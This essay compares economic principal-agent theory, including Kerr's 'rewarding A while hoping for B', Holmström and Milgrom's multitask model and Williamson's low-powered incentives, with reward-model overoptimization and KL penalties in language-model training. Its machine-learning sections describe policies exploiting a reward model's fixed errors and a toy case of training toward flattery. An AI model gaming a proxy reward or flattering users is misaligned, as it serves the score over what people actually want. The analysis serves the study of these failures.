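# Weak incentives for flawed measures, from multitask agency theory to KL penalties

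## Paying for a measure and training on a reward

Principal-agent theory, a branch of economics, studies how one party can get another to act on its behalf when it cannot watch everything the other does. Much of the theory concerns how far pay should depend on an observable sign of good work, and what goes wrong when that sign is a poor one. A similar problem arose later in machine learning. Developers train language models to score highly on a numerical reward, which is often a rough stand-in for what the developers want. Researchers in both fields have found reasons to give a flawed measure less weight than it could have.

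### A teacher paid by test scores

Take a school district that employs a teacher. The district is the principal, the party who wants something done, and the teacher is the agent, who does it and responds to the pay. The district wants children who read well, handle numbers, argue sensibly and stay curious. That is its true objective, and nobody can measure all of it. What the district can observe is a performance measure, here the class's score on a standardized test. Suppose the district pays

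$$w = s + b\,p$$

where $s$ is a salary, $p$ is the test score and $b$ is the extra pay per unit of score. Economists call $b$ the strength of the incentive. When $b$ is small the incentive is "low-powered", and at $b = 0$ the teacher earns a fixed wage. It helps to pick units so that one unit of score, produced by good teaching, is worth 1 to the district. Then $b = 1$ hands the teacher the whole value of an extra unit.

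Real schemes come close to this. Kane and Staiger (2002) report in *Volatility in School Test Scores* that California planned to spend 677 million dollars on teacher incentives in 2001, with bonuses of up to 25,000 dollars for teachers in the schools whose scores rose most. In Texas's current programme, the Teacher Incentive Allotment, districts use classroom observations and data on student growth to choose which teachers to reward (Texas Education Agency, 2026), a broader measure than a single test. The agency says the programme has awarded over 1 billion dollars since 2019.

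Teaching is also the field's standard example. Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) opens with the American debate over test-based pay for teachers, then shows when a fixed wage is best.

### Noise and distortion

A test score can be a flawed measure in two unrelated ways. It may contain noise, random variation that the teacher cannot influence. It may also contain distortion, which means that the teacher's actions affect the score differently from how they affect what the district cares about. Noise and distortion are separate reasons to tie pay only weakly to the score, and fixing one does not fix the other, though people often group them together as a "bad measure".

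School test scores are very noisy. Kane and Staiger studied the reading and maths scores of nearly 300,000 North Carolina pupils. An average American elementary school has only about 68 pupils in a grade, so a few unusually able or unruly children can shift its mean. Schools also differ little from each other, with less than 16 percent of the variation in pupils' scores lying between schools, a finding that goes back to the 1960s. As a result, the 95 percent confidence interval for such a school's mean runs from about the 25th to the 75th percentile of schools its size. One-off events, such as a flu season or a dog barking outside on the day of the test, add further noise. A single teacher's class is smaller than a whole grade, so chance differences in which pupils are enrolled should affect its mean more.

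In a companion article of the same year, *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*, the two economists estimated how much of a school's yearly improvement lasts. If scores were pure noise, this year's change and next year's would have a correlation of −0.5, because a lucky year tends to precede a fall. If every change were permanent, the correlation would be zero. For fourth-grade maths they found −0.37, which implies that about 74 percent of the variance in yearly changes is transitory. Rewarding yearly gains therefore rewards luck, and small schools' scores are more affected by luck, good or bad. Under North Carolina's award for the 25 schools with the largest gains, the smallest tenth of elementary schools were 23 times as likely to win as the largest tenth.

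Why should this weaken the teacher's pay? The standard answer runs through risk. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, sets it out for an agent with one task. Let the score be $p = e + \varepsilon$, where $e$ is effort and $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and let effort cost the teacher $\tfrac12 e^2$. An extra unit of effort brings in $b$ and costs $e$, so the teacher stops at $e = b$. Stronger pay buys more effort. It also makes the teacher's income swing with the noise, and a teacher who dislikes risk would give up $\tfrac12 r b^2 \sigma^2$ to be rid of those swings, where $r$ measures the dislike. The district ends up bearing this cost, since it has to offer a higher salary to fill the job. The joint surplus of district and teacher is the value of the effort, less its cost, less the cost of the risk:

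$$S(b) = b - \tfrac12 b^2 - \tfrac12 r\sigma^2 b^2, \qquad b^* = \frac{1}{1 + r\sigma^2}$$

The salary $s$ drops out because it only moves money from one party to the other. The best $b$ is one half when $r\sigma^2 = 1$ and one quarter when $r\sigma^2 = 3$. If the teacher does not mind risk ($r = 0$), the best $b$ is 1 however noisy the test, because noise does harm in this model only when the person bearing the risk dislikes it.

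Distortion needs neither noise nor dislike of risk. Holmström's lecture has an example with a perfectly exact measure, and Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, a survey of the theory, uses the same one with the costs filled in. The agent can do two things. Let $a_1$ be teaching the subject and $a_2$ be drilling the class in the tricks of the test format. Both raise the score equally, $p = a_1 + a_2$, but the district values only $a_1$. Each costs the teacher half its square. The teacher, earning $b$ for every unit of score from either source, sets $a_1 = a_2 = b$. The surplus is then the value of the teaching, less its cost, less the cost of the drilling:

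$$S(b) = b - \tfrac12 b^2 - \tfrac12 b^2$$

The best $b$ is again one half. At $b = 1$ the teacher produces teaching worth 1 at a total cost of 1, so the net value is zero.

When $r\sigma^2 = 1$, both surplus formulas equal $b - b^2$, so a district that saw only how its surplus varied with pay could not tell which problem it had. The difference would appear if the district tried to change something other than pay.

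| Change | Best $b$, noisy test | Best $b$, distorted test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average enough scores to halve $\sigma^2$ | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Hire a teacher who does not mind risk | 1 | 1/2 |
| Use a test that drilling cannot raise | 1/2 | 1 |

Averaging several years of scores reduces noise. Compared with using a single year, Kane and Staiger's best-weighted average of past years more than doubled the share of the variation in schools' later performance that one could forecast, and in most cases a plain average achieved over half of that gain. Averaging does not reduce distortion, and it could make the problem worse. If a district mistakes distortion for noise, averages its scores and then raises $b$ with more confidence, it will pay for more drilling.

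Holmström also recalls a more serious case than drilling. In the Atlanta public schools, an investigation found cheating on a 2009 competency test in 44 of 56 schools and found 178 teachers and principals guilty of correcting pupils' answers. In the model, altering an answer sheet is another $a_2$, one that takes little time and adds nothing the district wants.

A measure can also distort effort by leaving something out. Suppose the district values both arithmetic and curiosity, but the test covers only arithmetic. If teaching arithmetic took no time away from encouraging curiosity, the best $b$ in the simple model would still be 1, because paying for arithmetic would produce more of it without harming curiosity. Weak incentives become attractive when the two compete for the same hours. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), a plain-language account of the economics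 prize, describes this situation, with pay tied to scores drawing teachers away from creativity and independent thinking.

Gibbons concludes that "alignment is more important than noise". This doesn't follow from the algebra alone, because noise can push the best $b$ arbitrarily close to zero when $r\sigma^2$ is large enough. Gibbons was writing mainly about contracts between firms, which may be less averse to risk than individuals are, so the ranking is less obvious for someone like a teacher with a mortgage.

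### A language model trained on a reward model's score

In machine learning, developers train a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each possible output. For a language model, the outputs are responses to a prompt. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes the usual procedure. Developers begin with a reference policy, a model already trained to imitate responses written by people. People then compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one a person would prefer. The score it gives a response is called the proxy reward. Finally, the developers raise the policy's scores, either by reinforcement learning, which changes the network step by step, or by best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses from the unchanged network and keeps the one with the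 highest score.

The true objective is what people would really prefer, but asking them about every response is too expensive. In an artificial set-up, Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and called its score the "gold" reward. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, held back a tenth for testing, and trained proxy models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They could then optimize against a proxy and measure the gold score at every stage. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Overoptimization means going past this turning point, so that more proxy reward comes with less of the true objective.

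This experiment shows the problem more clearly than a school district ever could, because the experimenters have the true objective and can measure it whenever they want. The drawback is that the "human" is itself a network of the same family as the proxy, and real people's preferences may differ from a reward model in other ways.

Noise and distortion have relatives here too. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy equal to the gold reward $X$ plus an independent error $Z$. If both are normally distributed, choosing outputs with high proxy scores selects partly for real quality and partly for lucky errors, and the expected gold reward rises by

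$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

for each unit of proxy reward. With equal variances, half of every apparent gain is real. The gain is disappointing but it never turns into a loss, so well-behaved error of this kind cannot explain the fall that the experiments showed. Either the errors have a less convenient distribution or something other than independent error is at work.

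"Noise" also means something slightly different for a reward model. The luck in a test score comes after the teacher has done the work, so the teacher can't direct effort at it. A reward model's error is fixed once the model is trained, so the same response to the same prompt gets the same mistaken score every time. Training can therefore find and exploit these errors, which makes them behave more like distortion than like luck.

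### KL divergence

To talk about how far training has carried a policy from its starting point, researchers need a measure of distance between probability distributions. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a policy $\pi$ and a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

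where the sum runs over all possible outputs $x$. For each output one takes the ratio of its new probability to its old one, then the natural logarithm of that ratio, and averages the logarithms using the new probabilities as weights. The unit is the nat.

Suppose a model has only two possible responses to some prompt, a plain one and a flattering one, and that the reference policy gives each with probability one half. The reward model scores flattery higher, and after training the policy flatters nine times in ten. Then

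$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 \approx 0.37 \text{ nats}$$

If the policy had not moved, every ratio would be 1 and the divergence would be zero. If it had moved to constant flattery, the divergence would be $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats. The order of the two policies matters, since going from 90/10 to 50/50 gives about 0.51 nats instead of 0.37. If the new policy gives any probability to an output that the reference policy would never produce, the divergence is infinite.

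Real policies choose among many more outputs and can move much further from the starting policy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, keeping the best of 1,000 samples corresponds to a KL divergence of about 6 nats, and keeping the best of 60,000 corresponds to about 10.

KL divergence, measured in nats, shows how far the policy has moved from its reference but not in which direction. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can drift in ways that increase KL divergence without changing either the proxy or the gold reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal and add little divergence. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling to get the same improvement, and they warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods. A developer can nevertheless compute it during training without knowing anything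 about the true objective, which makes it practical to penalize. A KL penalty subtracts $\beta$ from the reward for every nat, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy nearer to its reference.

Economists and machine-learning researchers have both asked how strong the incentive should be to score well on a flawed measure that nobody can fix for now. Economists answered that pay should depend only weakly on the measure, and in some cases not on performance at all. Machine-learning researchers answered with KL penalties, with early stopping, which ends training before the proxy reward reaches its maximum, and with "mild" optimizers, which choose well by the proxy without seeking its maximum. These answers look alike, but whether they are the same needs testing term by term, because it is not obvious what in a training run corresponds to a teacher's dislike of risk or to the hours in a teacher's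 day.

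## 1975 to 1990: Kerr's "rewarding A, while hoping for B" and the puzzle of weak pay

In management, complaints about flawed measures predate economists' models of them. Steven Kerr, a management scholar, gave the problem its best-known name in a 1975 article, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, which Kerr (1995) updated under the same title. Both versions start from the premise that most organisms look for signs of what earns a reward and then do that, or pretend to, often at the expense of everything else. Kerr argues that many organizations reward the behaviour they want to discourage and offer nothing for the behaviour they want. This is distortion in the sense used above. Kerr's examples hardly involve luck or risk aversion.

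### Soldiers, professors and doctors

American soldiers in the Second World War wanted to go home, and could do so only when their side had won. In Vietnam, soldiers went home when their tour of duty ended, whether or not the war was won, and those who refused orders were more likely to be given a rest than punished. Kerr thinks this goes a long way to explain why soldiers obeyed in the Second World War and so often disobeyed in Vietnam. The contrast is a bit too neat, as Kerr partly admits. One private's obedience barely changed when the Second World War ended, so the promise of going home after victory gave each soldier less reason to obey than Kerr suggests.

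The university example is closer to what economists later modelled. Society hopes that professors will teach well, but universities pay and promote them almost entirely for research. Prizes for teaching are few and small, and publications impress other universities in a way that good teaching can't. Kerr points out that professors often have to choose between teaching and research, so rewarding research takes time away from students. Similarly, because employers and graduate schools look at grades, some students buy term papers or plagiarize.

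A doctor can err by calling a healthy person sick or a sick person healthy. Missing an illness brings guilt, embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit, while treating a healthy patient brings a fee and keeps a customer. Kerr concludes that doctors will tolerate many needless diagnoses to avoid a few missed ones. In 1995 he added a case from Broward County, Florida, where the courts paid psychiatrists $325 for an examination if they judged an elderly or disabled person incapacitated and $125 if they judged the person competent. Of the 598 cases begun and completed there in 1993, 570, or about 95 percent, ended in a finding of incapacity. The fee schedule is indefensible, but the 95 percent is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because families may mostly bring cases where the incapacity is obvious. A county that paid the same fee for either finding would have been a useful comparison.

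The 1975 article also had survey data from a manufacturer in the American Midwest whose managers complained that their staff were timid and flattered them. Kerr asked employees how much approval or disapproval they would expect for various actions. In one division, between 31 and 37 percent of those in the lower job grades expected approval for going along with the majority, agreeing with the boss or staying on everyone's good side. Kerr thought the managers were getting the behaviour their staff believed they rewarded. That is plausible, but the survey recorded only beliefs about rewards, and well over half the respondents did not expect approval for these things. Kerr left this case out of the update, where he recalls that reviewers disliked the tone of the original manuscript and that he added some data as part of a compromise to get it published.

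### The insurance company

The most useful case for the question of weak incentives is the health-claims division of a large insurer in the eastern United States. The firm wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately, and it measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. This mostly caught underpayments, because policyholders who were paid too much usually kept quiet. Clerks often could not tell from the doctor's statement which of two operations a patient had had, and writing to ask would have lowered the percentage of claims paid within two days, which the firm also measured. New clerks soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

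Pay, however, depended very little on any of this. Everyone got an annual rise: 5 percent for "outstanding" workers (at most two per section), 4 percent for nearly everybody else, and 3 percent for people whose conduct might have got them fired at another company. Kerr reports that many clerks were indifferent to the extra 1 percent, and that since an error could cost them only 1 percent, they tended to ignore the rule about paying doubtful claims.

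The measure favoured overpayment, but the reward was too small for many clerks to bother with. In 1975 Kerr concluded that the flat pay scale partly neutralized the bad measure, and that things would have been worse without it. The 1995 version gives nearly the same facts but says the pay scale made the situation "even worse", and Kerr does not explain the change. His description still supports the 1975 conclusion about overpayment, which was the problem he started with. One could fairly defend the 1995 verdict as a complaint about effort, because a clerk who does not care about 1 percent will not work hard at anything else either. Neither version gives a count of overpaid claims, so his evidence cannot settle the question.

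The firm did have one strong incentive. An employee who was absent or late three times within six months lost the whole 4 or 5 percent. Kerr says the company got attendance because that was what it really paid for. Some workers also gamed the rule, because it counted absences rather than days absent. A worker on a second absence could stay out sick until the first was more than six months old. Long-serving staff received tax-free sickness benefit worth 90 percent of their salary during that time.

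Kerr's *Organizational Rewards*, a later article for managers, illustrates the same lesson more sharply. One of the world's largest insurance companies had poor measures and gave its best performers only slightly larger rises than its worst. The measures did little harm because the rewards were "too insignificant". The firm then made the rewards more attractive without first fixing the measures, and many employees began to pursue the wrong priorities, compete destructively and game the numbers. This is close to an experiment on incentive strength, and the result is what the drilling example above would predict, but it is an anecdote without figures or a comparison group.

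### What Kerr recommends

Kerr asks organizations to reward the right behaviour. He never argues that they should reward less, though the insurance cases could easily be read that way. In 1975 he considered three remedies: hiring people who already share the organization's goals, training people to share them, and changing the rewards. He doubted that the first two would work and dropped them from the update, where the remaining remedy is for managers to find out what they currently reward and then change it. He grants that some soldiers will be patriotic and some employees will care about their jobs without any formal reward, but says an employer who relies on them is "only a fortunate bystander".

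In *Organizational Rewards*, Kerr argues that a firm should define what it wants, then measure it, and only then attach rewards. More attractive rewards put more weight on the measures, so a firm with bad measures should improve them before changing its rewards. Kerr accepts weak pay temporarily. He thinks that a firm can measure anything it has properly defined, and that getting people to do what they otherwise wouldn't typically takes 12 to 15 percent above base pay.

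Kerr describes one exception. A consumer-products company replaced individual sales commissions with a commission shared equally across each branch, so that its best sellers would have a reason to help the others. This weakens the link between a seller's own sales and pay in order to encourage help that the old commission didn't reward. Kerr thinks the shared commission may prove superior if the best sellers don't leave, but he treats it as a departure from his principles and does not build a general rule on it.

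Kerr names four reasons why firms so often reward the wrong behaviour, even though the remedy seems simple. Managers are fascinated by "objective" criteria and prefer simple numbers even where the work is not simple. They overemphasize highly visible behaviour, such as scoring baskets, at the expense of less visible behaviour, such as passing the ball. Sometimes the organization is hypocritical and is getting what it privately wants. Sometimes a concern for morality or fairness takes precedence over efficiency. For example, a fixed tour of duty gives soldiers a poor reason to fight, but it spreads the danger of war over more people.

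With that fourth cause, Kerr had already conceded much of the reply by Boettger and Greer (1994). *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* argues that the practice can be wise when an organization has conflicting goals. An army that wants both victory and a fair sharing of risk may sensibly choose a rule that would be a bad one if victory were its only goal. A university that wants both research and teaching may pay for research, because outsiders can judge it, and rely on professional pride for the teaching. I think Boettger and Greer are right where an organization really does want both A and B, since Kerr's examples show harm without showing that the organization could do better overall. Their argument is weaker where nobody wants A at all. Overpaying claims, for example, serves no competing goal of an insurer. They also don't settle how much to pay for A while hoping for B, which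 is the question economists took up. Kerr's update of the following year doesn't respond to them. It adds a table of further follies and a complaint that American whistleblowers, who could collect up to 30 percent of the sum stolen, had reason to let a fraud grow before reporting it.

### The economists' puzzle

Economists in the 1980s had to explain why real firms used so little performance pay, because in their standard model some was nearly always worth having.

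Hart and Holmström set out the basic model in *The Theory of Contracts*, a survey of the field from 1987. An agent can either work hard, $H$, or be lazy, $L$. The principal sees only the result $x$, which hard work makes better on average but does not guarantee. The principal is indifferent to risk and the agent dislikes it. If the principal is content with laziness, a constant wage is best, because it spares the agent all risk. If the principal wants hard work, the cheapest pay schedule $s(x)$ satisfies

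$$\frac{1}{u'(s(x))} = \lambda + \mu\left[1 - \frac{f_L(x)}{f_H(x)}\right]$$

Here $u'$ is the value to the agent of one more unit of money. The ratio $f_L/f_H$ is the likelihood of the result if the agent is lazy divided by its likelihood if the agent works hard. The constant $\lambda$ sets the general level of pay, and $\mu$ sets how much pay responds to the result. If $\mu$ were zero, the wage would be constant and the agent would be lazy, so $\mu$ must be positive.

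A numerical example shows how strong this conclusion is. Suppose the agent's utility is the logarithm of pay, and the agent would accept a guaranteed 100 for easy work or 122 for hard work. Hard work succeeds 80 percent of the time and easy work 40 percent. If the employer could see effort, it would pay 122 for hard work. Since it can't, the cheapest pay schedule that induces hard work pays about 135 after a success and 82 after a failure, which averages about 124. Being unable to see effort therefore costs the employer only about 2. A fixed wage of 100 is better only if hard work adds less than about 24 to the value of the agent's output.

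Only the agent's dislike of risk weakens the best incentive in this model. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains in its technical account of the 2016 economics prize that an agent who doesn't mind risk should pay the principal a fixed fee and keep everything the work brings in, as a franchise buyer does. This assumes the agent has enough money to pay the fee. In the linear formula above, $r\sigma^2$ has to reach 19 before $b^*$ falls to 5 percent, and no finite amount of risk brings it to zero. Risk might explain weak incentives in a job where luck affects results far more than effort does, but it is a much less convincing explanation where the employer has a good measure.

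Yet fixed wages were common in just such jobs. Holmström and Milgrom called it a "puzzle for this theory" that employment contracts so often specify them, and that incentives inside firms are so muted compared with those of the market. A magazine, for example, may pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed wage. Franchisees face steep incentives, while the managers of identical company-owned stores get no incentive pay. Sales are equally easy to count at both kinds of store and presumably about equally subject to luck, so noise cannot explain the difference. Some cautious people probably do choose to become managers while bolder ones buy franchises, but in the one-task model a manager would have to be very cautious for the best incentive to be zero.

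### High-powered markets, low-powered firms

Oliver Williamson, an economist who studied why firms exist, had a different explanation. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), he calls an incentive "high-powered" when an agent has the right to a stream of net revenue that depends partly on the agent's own efforts. A small-business owner has such an incentive, and a salaried manager mostly does not. He argues that high-powered incentives suit markets but work badly inside firms.

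He reaches this by asking why one enormous firm does not make everything. Such a firm could buy every small company, let each carry on as before, and step in only where coordination would help. Suppose a manufacturer buys a supplier, keeps the former owner on as manager, and promises that the division will still keep its net receipts. Because the manager no longer owns the machines, the manager can earn more by running them hard and putting off maintenance. The manufacturer controls the accounts and can reduce the manager's income by lowering the price it pays the division or charging it more for overheads. Since each side can foresee what the other might do, the firm tends to switch to paying a salary and regularly checking the manager's decisions.

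Some New England manufacturers tried the alternative around the start of the twentieth century. Under "inside contracting", a company supplied floor space, machinery and materials, and a contractor hired the workers and earned a negotiated price per piece. Williamson reports that contractors maintained the equipment poorly and favoured innovations that saved labour over those that saved material. They also held back improvements until they had negotiated their next contract, and the system eventually died out.

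Fairness between colleagues can also weaken incentives. When the conglomerate Tenneco bought Houston Oil and Minerals in 1980, it offered the smaller firm's staff special pay to keep them, but this conflicted with its commitment to treat all employees alike. By October 1981 it had lost 34 percent of Houston's managers and 25 percent of its exploration staff, many of them to independent producers who offered a share in the oil they found. Williamson calls his examples "merely suggestive", which seems right, because he picked them to illustrate the argument and did not look for firms where high-powered incentives had survived.

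Williamson (1988), in *The Logic of Economic Organization*, adds that a firm cannot easily promise to interfere only when it has good reason, because the manager has no reliable way to tell a good reason from an excuse, and courts rarely enforce agreements within a firm. A firm that uses low-powered incentives gives up some effort and takes on some bureaucracy in return for being able to adapt without haggling. Williamson thinks this is worth it mainly when buyer and supplier have invested in equipment or skills that are of little use to anyone else.

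The neglected machines, like the neglected students of Kerr's professors, are examples of distortion, not risk. The one-task model could not represent either example because its agent had only one thing to do. In 1991, Holmström and Milgrom extended the model to several tasks.

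## 1991: Holmström and Milgrom show when a fixed wage is best

The tasks in Holmström and Milgrom's model can be separate duties or two sides of one duty, such as speed and quality. Pay then affects what the agent works on as well as how hard, so an employer who can measure one task accurately might still choose not to tie pay to it.

### The model

The agent decides how much effort to put into each of $n$ tasks, $t = (t_1, \dots, t_n)$. These efforts cost the agent $C(t)$ and bring the principal a benefit $B(t)$. The principal may never observe $B$. It observes a set of signals

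$$x = \mu(t) + \varepsilon$$

where $\mu(t)$ is what the signals would show without noise and $\varepsilon$ is normally distributed noise. A covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how noisy each signal is and how far the errors move together. There can be fewer signals than tasks, and a signal can respond to things the principal doesn't want, such as manipulated accounts.

Pay is a salary plus a rate for each signal, $w = s + b^{\mathsf T}x$, where $b$ is now a list of rates. The agent's utility is $-e^{-r(w - C(t))}$, with $r$ again measuring dislike of risk. When pay is normally distributed, an agent with this utility function values it at its mean less $\tfrac12 r$ times its variance. The agent's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed sum that would be exactly as good as taking the job, is therefore

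$$CE = s + b^{\mathsf T}\mu(t) - C(t) - \tfrac12 r\, b^{\mathsf T}\Sigma b$$

The principal doesn't mind risk and expects to keep $B(t) - b^{\mathsf T}\mu(t) - s$. When one adds the two, the pay cancels and leaves the joint surplus:

$$S = B(t) - C(t) - \tfrac12 r\, b^{\mathsf T}\Sigma b$$

The principal wants to maximize this but controls only $b$. The agent chooses $t$ to maximize expected pay minus cost.

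To solve the problem, Holmström and Milgrom rescale the efforts so that $\mu(t) = t$. An agent who does some of every task works on each one until a further unit costs as much as it pays, so $b_i = C_i(t)$, where $C_i$ is the marginal cost of task $i$. Let $[C_{ij}]$ be the matrix of second derivatives of $C$, which shows how effort on one task changes the marginal cost of another. A small change $db$ in the rates changes the efforts by $[C_{ij}]^{-1}db$. Each extra unit of effort on task $i$ adds $B_i - C_i$, or $B_i - b_i$, to the surplus, and the extra risk in the agent's pay subtracts from it. At the best rates the gains and losses balance:

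$$[C_{ij}]^{-1}(B' - b) = r\Sigma b \quad\Longrightarrow\quad b = \left(I + r[C_{ij}]\Sigma\right)^{-1}B'$$

Here $B'$ lists the marginal benefits and $I$ is the identity matrix. If the tasks do not affect each other's costs and their noise is independent, the formula reduces to the one-task answer for each task, $b_i = B_i/(1 + rC_{ii}\sigma_i^2)$, and the principal can set each rate separately.

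In every other case, the right rate for one task depends on the rest of the job. The interactions that matter are those in the agent's costs. How the tasks combine to benefit the principal enters the formula only through the marginal benefits $B'$, because the agent responds to pay and effort, not to the principal's gains.

### One measured task and one unmeasured task

In the teacher example, $t_1$ is the teaching of basic skills, which a test measures with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $t_2$ is the encouragement of curiosity and higher-order thinking, which no test measures. The district can tie pay only to $t_1$. The teacher sets $C_1 = b$ for the tested work and $C_2 = 0$ for the untested work, so the teacher does the untested work until another hour of it is no longer worthwhile for its own sake.

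The cross-partial $C_{12}$ measures how much another unit of effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other. It is positive when the tasks compete, as when an hour of arithmetic drills leaves the teacher with less time and energy for discussion, and negative when doing one task makes the other easier.

Suppose the district raises $b$ a little and the teacher adds $dt_1$ of tested work. This pushes up the marginal cost of untested work by $C_{12}\,dt_1$. To bring it back to zero the teacher must change $t_2$ by $-(C_{12}/C_{22})\,dt_1$. Each unit of tested work that the district buys therefore costs it $C_{12}/C_{22}$ units of untested work. Allowing for this loss and for the risk gives

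$$b = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

The numerator is the value of tested work minus the value of the untested work it displaces. The denominator is the usual discount for noise. Even if the test has no noise ($\sigma^2 = 0$), the best rate is below $B_1$ whenever the tasks compete and the untested one has value.

Holmström explains in the Nobel lecture why some reduction in the rate is always worthwhile here. At the rate that would be ideal for the tested task alone, a small cut loses almost nothing, because the last unit of that task was worth only what it cost. The same cut brings a definite gain on the other task. An employer can encourage work by paying for it or by paying less for whatever competes with it, and only the second option remains when nobody can measure the work.

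### A worked example

Let each unit of either task be worth 1 to the district, so $B = t_1 + t_2$, and let the teacher's cost be

$$C = \tfrac12 t_1^2 + \tfrac12 t_2^2 + \gamma t_1 t_2 - (t_1 + t_2)$$

The parameter $\gamma$ is the cross-partial $C_{12}$. The last term makes work pleasant at first, so the teacher does some of both tasks even for a fixed wage. With no noise, the formula gives a best rate of $1 - \gamma$. When $\gamma = 0.5$, solving the teacher's two first-order conditions gives $t_1 = (0.5 + b)/0.75$ and $t_2 = (0.5 - 0.5b)/0.75$.

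| Rate $b$ | Tested work $t_1$ | Untested work $t_2$ | Surplus, no noise | Surplus, $r\sigma^2 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.29 | 1.05 | 0.48 | 2.14 | 2.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.17 | 2.04 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.50 |

At a rate of 1, the teacher puts no effort into curiosity, and the surplus is no higher than under a fixed wage. The surplus is highest at a rate of 0.5. Even at that rate, incentive pay on the test recovers only a quarter of the surplus lost under a fixed wage, compared with a district that could measure and pay for both tasks exactly. In that case, the teacher would do 1.33 of each task and the surplus would be about 2.67.

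Noise strengthens the case for weak pay. With $r\sigma^2 = 1$, the best rate falls to $0.5/1.75$, or about 0.29, compared with 0.5 in the one-task model. The gain over a fixed wage is less than 5 percent, so a district might reasonably choose the fixed wage if running the tests and the bonus scheme cost any real money.

The sign of $\gamma$ also matters. If the two kinds of teaching help each other, with $\gamma = -0.5$, the best noise-free rate is 1.5, more than the tested work is worth by itself. If $\gamma = 0.5$ but a unit of curiosity is worth 2.5, the best rate is −0.25, and the district should fine the teacher for good scores. Nobody would run such a scheme, partly because the teacher could easily lower the scores on purpose. When an agent can lower a measure without effort, a negative rate is useless and the best remaining rate is zero. This is one way Holmström and Milgrom arrive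 at zero pay for a desirable task that the principal can measure perfectly.

The formula finds the best rate only among those at which the teacher still does some of both tasks. In this example, once $\gamma$ exceeds 0.6, a district with an exact test does better by giving up on curiosity, paying the full rate of 1, and taking a surplus of 2 from arithmetic alone. Competition between tasks therefore justifies weak pay only if the district cannot make up for the neglected task with more of the measured one. With $B = t_1 + t_2$, more arithmetic can always make up for less curiosity.

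### Proposition 1: no bonus at all

The article's best-known result assumes that the principal cannot do without the unmeasured task. Its example is home remodelling, where contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and unpleasant and builders of offices and shops often accept such clauses. Holmström and Milgrom think this is because homeowners, unlike commercial buyers, mostly can't specify and check quality. They also mention a rival explanation, that homeowners keep changing the design and each change would void the deadline.

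Let $t_1$ be attention to finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and $t_2$ attention to detail, courtesy and good advice, which the homeowner can't. The model makes these assumptions:

- The contractor's cost depends only on total time, $C(t_1 + t_2)$, so an hour is an hour whatever the contractor does with it.
- The contractor would willingly work a total time $\bar t > 0$ for a fixed fee, because cost is lowest there.
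- Both kinds of attention are valuable, but without any attention to quality the job is worthless: $B(t_1, 0) = 0$ for every $t_1$.

Holmström and Milgrom prove that the best contract sets $b = 0$ by comparing it with the alternatives. Under a fixed fee, the contractor works a total of $\bar t$ and does not care how to divide it between the two tasks, so the homeowner can ask for the best division. The surplus is then the maximum of $B(\bar t - t_2, t_2) - C(\bar t)$ over $t_2$, and the benefit $B$ at that division is positive.

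Now let $b$ be positive, however small. Moving an hour from quality to speed takes no extra effort and raises the contractor's pay, so the contractor moves every hour and $t_2 = 0$. The job is then worthless, which leaves $-C(t_1) - \tfrac12 r b^2\sigma^2$. This can't exceed $-C(\bar t)$, since $\bar t$ is the amount of work that minimizes $C$, and it is less than the fixed fee gives.

If $b$ is negative, the contractor ignores the deadline and spends all of $\bar t$ on quality. The homeowner could have asked for the same division of time under a fixed fee, without making the contractor bear any risk. So no other rate is better than zero.

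The fixed fee is still best when the contractor is indifferent to risk ($r = 0$) and the homeowner can time the job to the minute. In the one-task model, full-strength pay was best under these conditions.

For example, let $C = \tfrac12(t_1 + t_2 - 2)^2 - 2$, so that $\bar t = 2$, and let $B = 2\sqrt{t_1 t_2}$. Under a fixed fee the contractor spends one unit on each task and the surplus is 4. A bonus of 0.1 per unit of speed makes the contractor work 2.1 units, all of them on speed, and the surplus falls to just under 2. Any positive bonus, however small, would cause almost all of this loss, so under these assumptions even a very weak incentive is not safe.

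The same reasoning applies to factory piece rates, which Holmström and Milgrom describe as fairly rare and usually accompanied by careful checks on quality. It also applies to people who divide their time between their own projects and a team project. If no one can tell who contributed what to the team project, a bonus for individual projects will draw effort away from it.

### The work people do for a fixed wage

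Proposition 1 would be of little use if people on a fixed wage did nothing. Holmström and Milgrom assume that a worker enjoys working up to some limit and needs incentives only to go beyond it. Most earlier models had assumed that agents do no work without incentive pay. Holmström and Milgrom point out that this assumption was harmless with one task, because the amount an agent would do anyway didn't affect the best contract, but it matters a great deal with several tasks.

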